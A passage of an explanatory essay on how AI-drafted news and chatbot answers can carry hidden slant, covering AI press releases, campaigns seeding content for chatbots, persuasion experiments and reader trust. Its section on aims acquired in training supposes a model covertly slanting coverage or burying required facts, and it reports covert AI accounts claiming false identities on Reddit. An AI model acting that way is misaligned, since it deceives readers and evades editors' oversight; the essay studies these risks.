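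Those figures measure who worded the releases, but releases were already one-sided when people wrote them all. The clearer change is in volume. HelloNation, which issues marketing articles in an editorial style for local businesses, put out 2,265 releases in about a year, about six a day. Pangram classed 2,198 of them as entirely AI-written and one as human-written. Small businesses that could never have afforded a press agent can now supply newspapers with copy that resembles journalism. Aerts counted what companies sent out, so the share that newspapers print is unknown.

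### Text written for chatbots

Other organisations write for the chatbots that readers and reporters consult. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank and publishes reports on Israel, the Palestinians and antisemitism. Piro, an American marketing firm, runs it on behalf of the Israeli government's advertising agency, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. The institute published 124 reports with more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). The AI detector Pangram classed all three reports that 404 Media tested as AI-written, apart from the bibliographies. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged all twelve reports tested for Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026).

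Piro advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Hanover's reports accordingly have footnotes, statistics and a neutral tone, and they sometimes contradict the Israeli government. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Israel's prime minister has promoted that explanation. The reports steer readers more through their choice of subjects and evidence. One report examined popular videos about the war in Gaza and found that most of their contested claims favoured the Palestinian side. Many reports end by linking their topic to rising antisemitism.

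A report can serve its sponsor even if everything in it is right. The Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) compared how ChatGPT and Reddit's search answered the same 20 questions. ChatGPT refuted the conspiracy theory every time, while Reddit affirmed it about seven to one. Few people would object to that finding, and publishing it may make chatbots more likely to treat the institute's site as reliable on other questions. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record to counter misinformation about Israel.

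A careful visitor can find out who is behind Hanover, because a notice at the foot of each page names Piro, and Piro files the reports with the US Justice Department as a registered foreign agent. Someone who asks a chatbot may never see that notice. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* records tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited Hanover when asked neutral questions. Responsible Statecraft reports that a former Trump campaign manager set up another group of pro-Israel websites as part of a $46.5 million contract, and that chatbots cite these too, often without flagging them as part of an Israeli campaign. A reporter who asks a chatbot for background could therefore pass on facts that a sponsor selected, without knowing that a sponsor was involved.

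Russia's Pravda network, an older attempt of this kind, consists of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a count of 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at chatbots' training data than at human readers. Such articles can end up in training data, or a chatbot can find them when it searches the web. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training data and filtered other Russian-language pages by topic. Their filter also tilts what the model learns, though they describe it openly and give their reasons.

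How well the network's seeding appears to work depends on what testers ask. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had used obscure prompts and counted as repeats answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network, nearly always in reply to narrow questions that reputable media had not covered. They call such gaps data voids and think these explain the citations better than successful seeding does.

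A propagandist can create a data void, however, by inventing an event that nobody else has reason to report. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those cases (about a fifth of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about a third). When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral gave answers ranging from a denial to an unqualified yes. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reports that chatbots did better in a test by NPR and NewsGuard of falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and outperformed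 search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

In the largest of these tests, AI assistants cited openly Russian sources far more often than the covert Pravda network. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Only 1% of those citations went to the Pravda network. Most went to Russian state media and institutions, usually on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain them either. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants select sources in each language. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated, even though Russia had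 not hidden its role.

### Slant learned from data

A model can also slant news without serving anyone's goals. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles in random order and measured the leaning of their summaries. A balanced summary would draw about a third of its content from each group, but none of the model families produced summaries this balanced. Meta's Llama 3 models drew between 50% and 56% of their content from the right-wing articles. Among the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the smaller ones leaned left and the largest leaned towards the centre-right. A company with a political goal probably wouldn't have built one family to lean both ways, so these slants look accidental.

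More reassuringly, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) found that summaries by web browsers with built-in AI reduced political bias and negative emotion, and Kennedy and colleagues also found a shift towards the centre. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the uneven summaries, because a text can sound neutral while taking most of its material from one side. For example, Version 1 would still favour the quarry even if it called the activists "residents".

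A model's slant can even run against what its developer presumably wanted. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four models that developers had adapted from the same base model for different language communities. It tested them with questions in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime narratives, including denials of the atrocities at Bucha. The model made for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, and the model made for Russian users rejected it most firmly. The training texts and the language of the question mattered more than the community the model was made for.

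A neutral tone can do harm. Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, had people compare original articles by journalists with AI-edited and AI-generated ones. The models rarely introduced new bias and often moved towards neutrality. But in articles on human rights, the measured tone could reduce the presence of relevant voices and make misinformation more convincing. A state-of-the-art program for measuring bias missed some patterns that people saw, which is a reason for caution about automated scores in other studies.

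Rewriting press releases with AI could make them more persuasive. When a release promises a "world-class" quarry, the adjective alerts readers that someone is selling something. If a reporter has a model turn the release into plain news prose, the adjective disappears but the company's choice of facts remains. Readers lose the warning, even though the reporter didn't intend to help the company.

### Aims acquired in training

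A model might also develop a goal that nobody gave it and slant the news to pursue that goal. Some writers on AI risk expect future systems to have an incentive to shape public opinion, to the extent that they develop interests of their own.

A model that slants news out of habit could produce the same archive as one that does so to pursue an aim, but the two should behave differently when someone blocks their usual method. Suppose an editor requires every report to mention the wells. A model that only had a habit of omitting them would comply, and the slant would shrink, while a model with an aim might mention them in the last line or quote the least convincing resident about them. *Corporate Loyalty* describes some models as seeming to pursue the goal of protecting their makers' reputations, but downplaying scandals could equally be a habit, and it is the company that benefits. The possibility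 that a model would slant news to pursue an aim of its own remains a fear, with no observed cases.

### What AI changes for owners and press agents

Newspaper owners and press agents used every technique in the two reports of the hearing long before language models existed. They hired writers who agreed with them, fed stories to friendly reporters and paid for research that suited them. AI may still change how much of this they can do and how many people they need to do it.

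Although writing has become very cheap, campaigns are still expensive. Piro's filings include invoices for $900,000 and $100,000. Divided by the 560,000 words Hanover published in its first nine days, the total comes to about $1.80 a word, a rate many magazine writers would accept. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the median price of training a model on an author and generating 100,000 words was $81, so 560,000 words would cost about $450. The true price per word of Hanover's text was lower than $1.80, because the invoices also covered audience research, scripts and distribution, and Hanover went on publishing. Even so, the text was probably a small part of the budget, and a client who can't pay for the rest may gain little from cheap writing.

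Speed is a bigger change. Hanover published about 62,000 words a day, which would take around 60 researchers writing 1,000 words each. A large staff makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose each person who knows of a hidden slant has a 5% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. With 60 people, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. With three people, it is 14%. A smaller staff also includes fewer people who might refuse an assignment or argue for including the missing hydrologist. If a model refuses, the client can try another.

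Models also apply a slant more consistently than people do. If 1,500 newspapers each lean by a typical 10 points in independent directions, their average lean will typically be 10/√1,500, or about a quarter of a point. If they all draft with a model that tilts every report two points the same way, those tilts do not cancel, and the average shifts by the full two points. An owner of many newspapers could always tell them to take the same position, but reporters and editors would each have applied the instruction differently. A single AI company's model could also reach newspapers that have no owner in common.

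Using AI can also create new evidence of someone's influence. Instructions to a model are written down and may survive in logs, whereas an owner's spoken hint to an editor may leave no record. OpenAI could ban the accounts promoting the Burke Institute because their operators were using its service. A campaign that runs an openly available model on its own computers avoids that scrutiny, though it still has to pay people and publish somewhere. Politico first reported on the Hanover Institute from Piro's filing with the Justice Department, which would have existed even if people had written every report.

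## How much readers would be moved

Hidden slant harms the public only if it changes what readers think or do. The fifth premise of the worry is that a few models write for many outlets, so small tilts add up. Testing this premise requires knowing how much a single slanted text influences a reader, and how much of that effect remains across many readers and outlets. Experiments measure the effect on a single reader fairly well, but the evidence on the combined effect consists of a handful of studies of real news and some arithmetic.

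Researchers usually report these effects in percentage points, but on two scales. Some count the share of people who agree with a claim, so a one-point rise means one more person in a hundred agrees. Others ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the change in the average. On that scale, a one-point rise could mean that everyone's rating rose slightly but nobody switched from disagreeing to agreeing.

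### Reading a single text

The largest effects come from one of the oldest experiments. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write new articles making the same points. Among people who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

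With better prompts and the best of three articles on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7%. That figure overstates how persuasive the model would be in practice, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the articles that had done best in the survey, and a propagandist could not know in advance which those would be. Effects of around 20 points are probably also partly due to the choice of claims, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Few people have a firm opinion about that, so many will believe what an article tells them.

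Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, repeated the test with articles from a real propaganda campaign. DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but a Russian influence operation ran it. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from elsewhere. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media, sometimes with instructions to be cynical about the American government and NATO. With AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day and covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both kinds raised agreement with the article's thesis. The copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible either way.

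On ordinary policy questions the effects are smaller, and AI-written and human-written messages are again about equally persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a comparison with 25,982 participants in which AI-written messages moved people by 9 points and human-written messages by 8.

A more recent experiment is closer to newspaper opinion writing because it compares people's own paragraphs with ones a model wrote for them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had British adults write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for the same person, based on the person's own text, a few bullet points or just a rating of the proposal. The writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23%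 of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. Other people rated the writers as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8) and much more informative (23.4) when they used AI.

In June 2026, 7,996 new readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading one of these paragraphs. The AI paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further than the human ones. The advantage was 2.87 points where AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer, and there was no detectable advantage where it had changed that impression little. A columnist who has a chatbot turn a few notes into a column may therefore approve and publish something slightly more persuasive and more extreme than intended, without noticing the difference. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

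Slanted AI writing can also influence readers when nobody told the AI to persuade. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read GPT-4o's default summaries and others read Wikipedia's entries. GPT-4o's summaries influenced readers' opinions. The researchers call the effects modest but think they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

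*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes the news experiment closest to the two versions of the quarry hearing. In the study, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrote an article about American emergency managers who doubted they could count on federal disaster aid. The rewrites had a neutral or an extreme tone and presented either one perspective or two. Each version, including the original, had 45 readers. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

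| Version | Bias | Trustworthiness | Imbalance of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral tone, two perspectives | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral tone, one perspective | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Extreme tone, two perspectives | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Extreme tone, one perspective | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

The differences between versions were too small to be statistically reliable. Readers reacted to the extreme tone, which raised disgust from 2.62 to as much as 3.36 on a five-point scale, but they seem not to have noticed when a side was missing. That fits the argument that slant by omission is hard to see. But 45 readers per version is too few to detect a modest difference, and readers who rated even the original at 5.33 for imbalance may not have read very closely. Khatiwada and colleagues also asked what readers thought of the article and its arguments,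 not whether their opinion of disaster aid had changed.

### Arguing with a chatbot

The effects in conversation are larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Some participants read a 200-word message by a model instead. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than reading its message did, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) more. The messages alone must therefore have moved people by about 7 points.

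In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance.

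| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 12.9 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Of the people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to other people, depending on the group. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

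The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives, not from its style. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by limiting the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' (55 words, down from 294) and making it wait about a minute and a half before each one. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the AI then did as well as the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in effect and was a better predictor than the number of words. Thirteen groups are few, and nobody varied the number of claims on its own, but the 2025 study is consistent with this result. In that study, instructions to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values.

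In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to provide real ones. A press agent may therefore have little need to lie, because a long series of true facts favouring one side should work about as well. If information accounts for most of the persuasion, removing the stylistic signs of AI writing makes a model harder to recognise but not much more persuasive.

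Articles can be full of facts too, so some of this should carry over to news. But the AI wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation (6.5 turns of 294 words), several times the length of a short news report, and it could answer each objection as it came up. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes because a survey was paying people to take part, whereas a newspaper reader can stop at the headline. On the other hand, someone who argues with you is obviously trying to change your mind, while a news report under a trusted name puts few people on their guard. I know of no experiment that measures the net effect of these differences, so I would treat the conversation results as a ceiling for what one article could do.

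The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people who had discussed policy, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had vanished after four and a half months. Goldstein, Wack, Röttger and their colleagues all measured agreement right after people read a text, so their results can't show how long an article's effect lasts.

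### The covert accounts on Reddit

All these participants knew they were in a study, unlike the members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted comments there from AI accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. For each post the system drafted 16 replies, had a model choose the most promising one and published it after a random delay. Some replies drew on guesses about the person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, based on the person's posting history. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal experience.

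Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view, and the publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. So covert AI text changed some people's stated views outside a survey. Deltas don't measure how far anyone's view moved, so they can't be converted into percentage points. The released comments don't show which model or method produced them. The forum also attracts people who want their opinions challenged. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them after it ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the researchers' preprint is no longer available.

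The guesses about age and politics may have mattered less than the public reaction suggests. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or a person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed. But Hackenburg and colleagues later tested several ways of personalising arguments on a much larger sample and found an average gain of 0.43 points, never more than 1. This is mildly reassuring about tailored news, but it applies to arguments about a fixed issue, and a newspaper that tailors its coverage can also choose which issues each reader hears about.

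### Slanted news in the field

The best evidence that slanted news changes votes comes from television. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compares American towns with and without the conservative channel, which cable companies added town by town after its launch in October 1996. By the 2000 election, about a fifth of the 9,256 towns studied had it. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in the others, after allowing for differences in population and local cable service.

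Only some people in those towns watched Fox News. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel convinced between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the audience is hard to measure. Nationwide, that came to about 200,000 votes, in an election that was decided by 537 votes in Florida. The channel offered years of daily exposure, which no experiment matches, but its slant was also far stronger than anything researchers have found in AI-written news.

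King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to join an experiment on coordinated coverage, described in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. Groups of outlets published articles on the same subject in a week the researchers picked at random. Over that week, Twitter posts about the broad policy area rose by 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or roughly 9% of a normal week's. A few small outlets acting together can evidently change what people across the country discuss. The rise in posts doesn't show how many people changed their minds, however. Journalists also wrote these articles, and the outlets knew they were coordinating, whereas outlets that use the same AI model could end up coordinating without knowing it.

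So far, the 2026 elections have produced more evidence that campaigns use AI than that it influences voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns now have AI hold text conversations with voters, including a company's own case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The studies of campaign material and of chatbots' answers in Latvia, described in earlier sections, measured AI's output but not its effect on voters. That effect is hard to measure because an election has a single result and no control group. The Fox News study got around this by comparing towns, and a similar comparison may be possible for newspapers, since some owners use AI heavily and others hardly at all. But an effect much smaller than that of Fox News would be very hard to detect in election results.

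### Ten million readers and one model

Suppose ten million people get their news from 100 outlets with 100,000 readers each. Suppose also that, before a national referendum, each outlet's tilted coverage moves 1% of its readers, or 1,000 people, to the side it favours.

If the outlets lean independently, most of the shifts cancel out, as they did for the 1,500 newspapers in the earlier example. The net shift is typically 1,000 × √100 = 10,000 readers, or a tenth of a point. If the outlets all use the same model, none of the shifts cancel out, and the net shift is 100,000 readers.

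Real outlets will fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two outlets' tilts (0 when they are independent, 1 when they are identical), s is the shift at each outlet and N is the number of outlets, then

typical net shift = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

| Correlation between outlets' tilts | Typical net shift | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.10 points | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 points | 33,000 |
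| 0.5 | 0.71 points | 71,000 |
| 1 (one shared tilt) | 1 point | 100,000 |

Even a weak correlation between outlets' tilts prevents most of the cancelling. At ρ = 0.1, the net shift can't fall below about 0.32 points, however many outlets there are. Cancelling also reduces only the national shift, so readers in a town with one newspaper get that newspaper's full tilt whether or not outlets' tilts are correlated.

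Using models from several companies would help less than one might hope, because their biases are similar. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models from five families draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism, and the families mostly shifted them in similar directions. Röttger and colleagues also found no case in which two of the three models significantly changed readers' impressions of a writer in opposite directions.

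Tsirtsis and colleagues also show how a tilt can grow when people influence one another. In their mathematical model, each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1. At every step it becomes a weighted average of the person's original opinion and the opinions that others express, after an AI has edited them. The simplest kind of editing pulls each opinion x towards a value ν that the AI treats as neutral:

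edited opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

In one example, everyone starts at 0.5, gives their original opinion a weight of 0.2, and reads posts edited with m = 0.95 and ν = 1. A single edit moves an opinion from 0.5 to 0.525. People then write new posts that reflect the shift, the AI edits those too, and opinions settle at about 0.583. The final shift of 0.083 is more than three times the first. This example applies to a platform where an AI edits everything people say to each other. A tilt in newspapers should grow less, because no AI edits what readers say when they discuss the news in person.

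The example is also generous in assuming that AI drafts all the news its ten million readers see. The newspaper audit flagged 9.1% of articles in 2025. If only that share of what people read carried the tilt, and the effect shrank in proportion, the number of readers moved would fall from 100,000 to about 9,000. At the 1.7% flagged in the largest papers, it would be 1,700.

A full point is also a somewhat high estimate. The 200-word messages moved people by about 7 points, so messages for and against a proposal might leave readers 14 points apart. If news reports were as persuasive as those messages, which is doubtful, a model that switched 5 in every 100 reports from one side to the other would shift average agreement by 0.7 points (0.05 × 14) before any of the effect faded. An auditor with the outlets' combined archive could detect such a tilt long before a pollster could measure its effect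 on opinion.

A tilt shared across outlets may even be an improvement. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* suggests that one model might pull both left-wing and right-wing outlets towards the middle. Their readers would then see less partisan news, but they would all miss any facts that the model tends to leave out.

### The sceptics' case

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. In their view, a shortage of false stories has never limited how much misinformation people read, because anyone who wants such stories can already find more than they could read. Most people don't want them and get most of their news from mainstream sources, while a small and unusually partisan group reads most of the misinformation. They expect better-written falsehoods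 to add little, because good prose won't win over people who distrust the source, and personalized falsehoods must still reach their targets. The finding that persuasion fades also supports their argument.

Some of the later evidence supports Simon, Altay and Mercier. DC Weekly published far more after it adopted AI and was no more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that how many people see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach can matter more than quality. But Simon, Altay and Mercier are mainly concerned with false content, much of it from sources that few people trust. The worry about AI news is slant in sources that people already read, and some of their arguments apply to that case better than others.

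The argument from demand is weakest there. People read their newspaper to find out what happened at the quarry hearing, and they get the slant whether or not they want it. Fact-checkers can't remove it. The newsletter article *Believe Me* says that a misleading article that contains no false facts can only be "frame-checked", which is much harder. But readers in such a town have always depended on somebody's choice of facts, so AI makes things worse only if the model's choices are more slanted than the reporter's were, or more alike from one newspaper to the next.

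Readers' freedom to choose their sources is a better defence. A newspaper that leans openly against its readers' views will lose some of them, which limits how far any owner can slant the coverage. But readers won't leave over omissions they don't notice, and if rival newspapers draft with similar models, a reader who switches may find the same facts missing. The defence is therefore strongest on national politics, where readers know the arguments of both sides, and weakest on local and technical questions.

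The sceptics are right that better prose adds little, at least if readers are persuaded mainly by information. But a newspaper that readers already trust doesn't need to persuade them. Telling readers that a machine wrote the text may not reduce its influence either, since research so far has not found that an AI label makes a message less persuasive.

Fading is a strong reason not to worry about any single article, but newspapers come out every day, so the effects can build up. Suppose each slanted article moves a reader by 1 point and 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month, close to what the 2025 study found for conversations. With one such article a month, the shift right after reading levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. With one a week, it levels off at about 5 points. The real decay probably slows over time. If only 40% survived each month, almost nothing would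 be left after ten months, but the AI conversations still had 14% of their effect by then.

That calculation assumes that the twentieth article works as well as the first. It probably doesn't, because the most persuadable readers are persuaded early and repeated facts are no longer new. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs to be tested. The Fox News estimates suggest that years of exposure can have a lasting effect on viewers, but those viewers could work out which side the channel was on.

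## What happens to trust when readers cannot tell

Slanted AI writing could make the news less useful even if it changed few opinions. Readers who know that some articles serve hidden goals, but can't tell which, may believe every article a little less. They would then learn less from the accurate ones.

### Taking a reporter's word

Few people in the quarry town attended the hearing, and even fewer could check the hydrologist's figures. The rest relied on what they were told, which philosophers call testimony. In *Seeing is not believing*, Don Fallis explains that people have limited time and energy, so they need some sources they can trust without much checking.

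Recordings help keep testimony honest. Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that people can reasonably trust one another's accounts partly because someone may have recorded the event. A councillor who misdescribes a hearing risks being contradicted by a resident's video. Deepfakes, recordings fabricated with machine learning, reduce that risk because the councillor can call the video a fake.

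In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. On this account, a recording R carries the information that an event S happened if R is more likely to exist when S happened than when it didn't. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, set out the measure as a ratio:

information that R carries about S = P(R | S) / P(R | not S)

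Suppose a video shows the quarry's director promising to pay for new wells. If the director made the promise, there is a 50% chance that such a video would circulate. If not, the chance is 1%, because a convincing fake is expensive. The video is therefore 50 times as likely to circulate if the promise was made, and a viewer who had thought the promise as likely as not should now be 98% sure of it. If cheap software raises the 1% to 25%, the video is only twice as likely to circulate if the promise was made, and the same viewer should be only 67% sure. Even a genuine video of the promise is then much weaker evidence.

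Fallis compares this with harmless snakes that have the stripes of the venomous coral snake. As the lookalikes become more common, a predator can learn less from the stripes about whether a snake is venomous. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains the analogy.

### What good prose tells a reader

Good prose would be a sign of honesty in the same way only if honest writers wrote well more often than dishonest ones, and there is little reason to think they ever did. Press agents write well for a living, and the quarry company could always afford a better writer than the residents could. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) reports that people who rated false news articles about climate change, gender and vaccines trusted those written by AI as much as those written by people. They trusted the AI's articles more when the articles opposed vaccines.

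But writing has carried information about effort and skill. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for single tasks. Before chatbots spread, employers preferred applicants who tailored their letters to the job. A letter one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. This preference made sense because applicants who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job. After chatbots spread, employers gave tailoring far less weight, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

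A similar inference may have worked for news. A reporter who wrote carefully had perhaps also been careful with the facts, and a machine-like style suggested that nobody had been. AI-generated articles in the newspaper audit had a high error rate, so readers who recognised the style had a reason to check the facts. If models lose the style but keep making mistakes, readers lose a useful warning about carelessness. The fourth premise of the worry requires that they lose a warning about hidden goals, and the style gave them much less of that.

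Atencia-Linares and Artiga think Fallis exaggerates the threat from deepfakes, because signals can be reliable for reasons other than being hard to fake. They list four such reasons in animal communication, and each has a counterpart in news.

| Safeguard | Among animals | In news |
|---|---|---|
| Common interest | Chicks beg when hungry, and their parents want them fed | A weather forecaster and the readers both want the forecast to be right |
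| Signals that are hard to fake | A spider's weight determines how strongly it can shake a web | A named resident tells the same story to anyone who calls |
| Cost | Only a fit peacock can afford a large tail | An investigation takes months |
| Punishment | Rhesus monkeys harass one that finds food and keeps quiet | A reporter who invents quotations loses the job |

AI makes writing easier, but this weakens only the third safeguard, and only in part, since a model can't sit through the hearing or persuade the hydrologist to talk. When Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote, a convincing deepfake still took a graphics processor, editing skill and a lot of footage, so video was harder to fake than it is now. Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that much of people's trust in recordings rests on social norms, which is another reason for calm. Trust in prose depends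 on those norms even more, because anyone could always make prose up.

None of the four safeguards works well against a hidden sponsor, and this was already true when people wrote the columns. The sponsor's interests differ from the readers', a real resident may agree to sign the column, the sponsor can pay for it, and nobody can punish a sponsor who stays hidden.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Readers are worse off when they believe slanted news or doubt sound news, so a rise in trust is good only if the articles deserve it. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans and people from other countries rated true and fake news about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The South Africans were more trusting, with an average rating of 3.45 against 3.04 for the others. They made fewer mistakes about the true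 articles but more about the fake ones.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles and 50 of them are covertly slanted. A reader who believes an article moves one step towards the truth if it is sound and one step away if it is slanted. Suppose also that half of the slanted articles read as if a machine wrote them, as do one in ten of the sound ones, which is roughly the share that the newspaper audit flagged.

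| What readers do | Steps towards the truth | Steps away | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everything | 950 | 50 | 900 |
| Discount every article by 20% | 760 | 40 | 720 |
| Ignore articles that sound machine-written | 855 | 25 | 830 |
| Recognise and ignore the slanted ones | 950 | 0 | 950 |

If readers discount everything by 20%, they avoid 10 steps in the wrong direction but lose 190 in the right one. Ignoring the machine-sounding articles also does more harm than good, even if all 50 slanted articles sound that way, because honest reporters use chatbots too. In this example, readers who can't recognise machine writing are better off than those who recognise it and distrust it.

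The general discount becomes worthwhile when one slanted article does more than 19 times as much harm as one sound article does good. A misleading front page on the morning of the vote might do that much harm. Atencia-Linares and Artiga describe the same trade-off for insects. An insect can benefit from continuing to visit flowers even when most are fakes that merely lack pollen, but if the fakes eat insects, a few may be enough to make it stop. Most slanted articles are probably closer to the fakes that merely lack pollen, since readers learn even from version 1 of the hearing report that the council put off its decision.

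Harris points out that refusing to believe things can leave people knowing less, because nobody can know what they don't believe. Some people respond to fake news by avoiding news altogether. Others could tell real reports from fake ones but decide that checking would take too long. Readers may already distrust too much of what they read. *Echoes of Doubt* cites research finding that people come across misinformation online less often than commonly assumed, while public concern about it is fairly high.

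### What readers do when they learn that AI was involved

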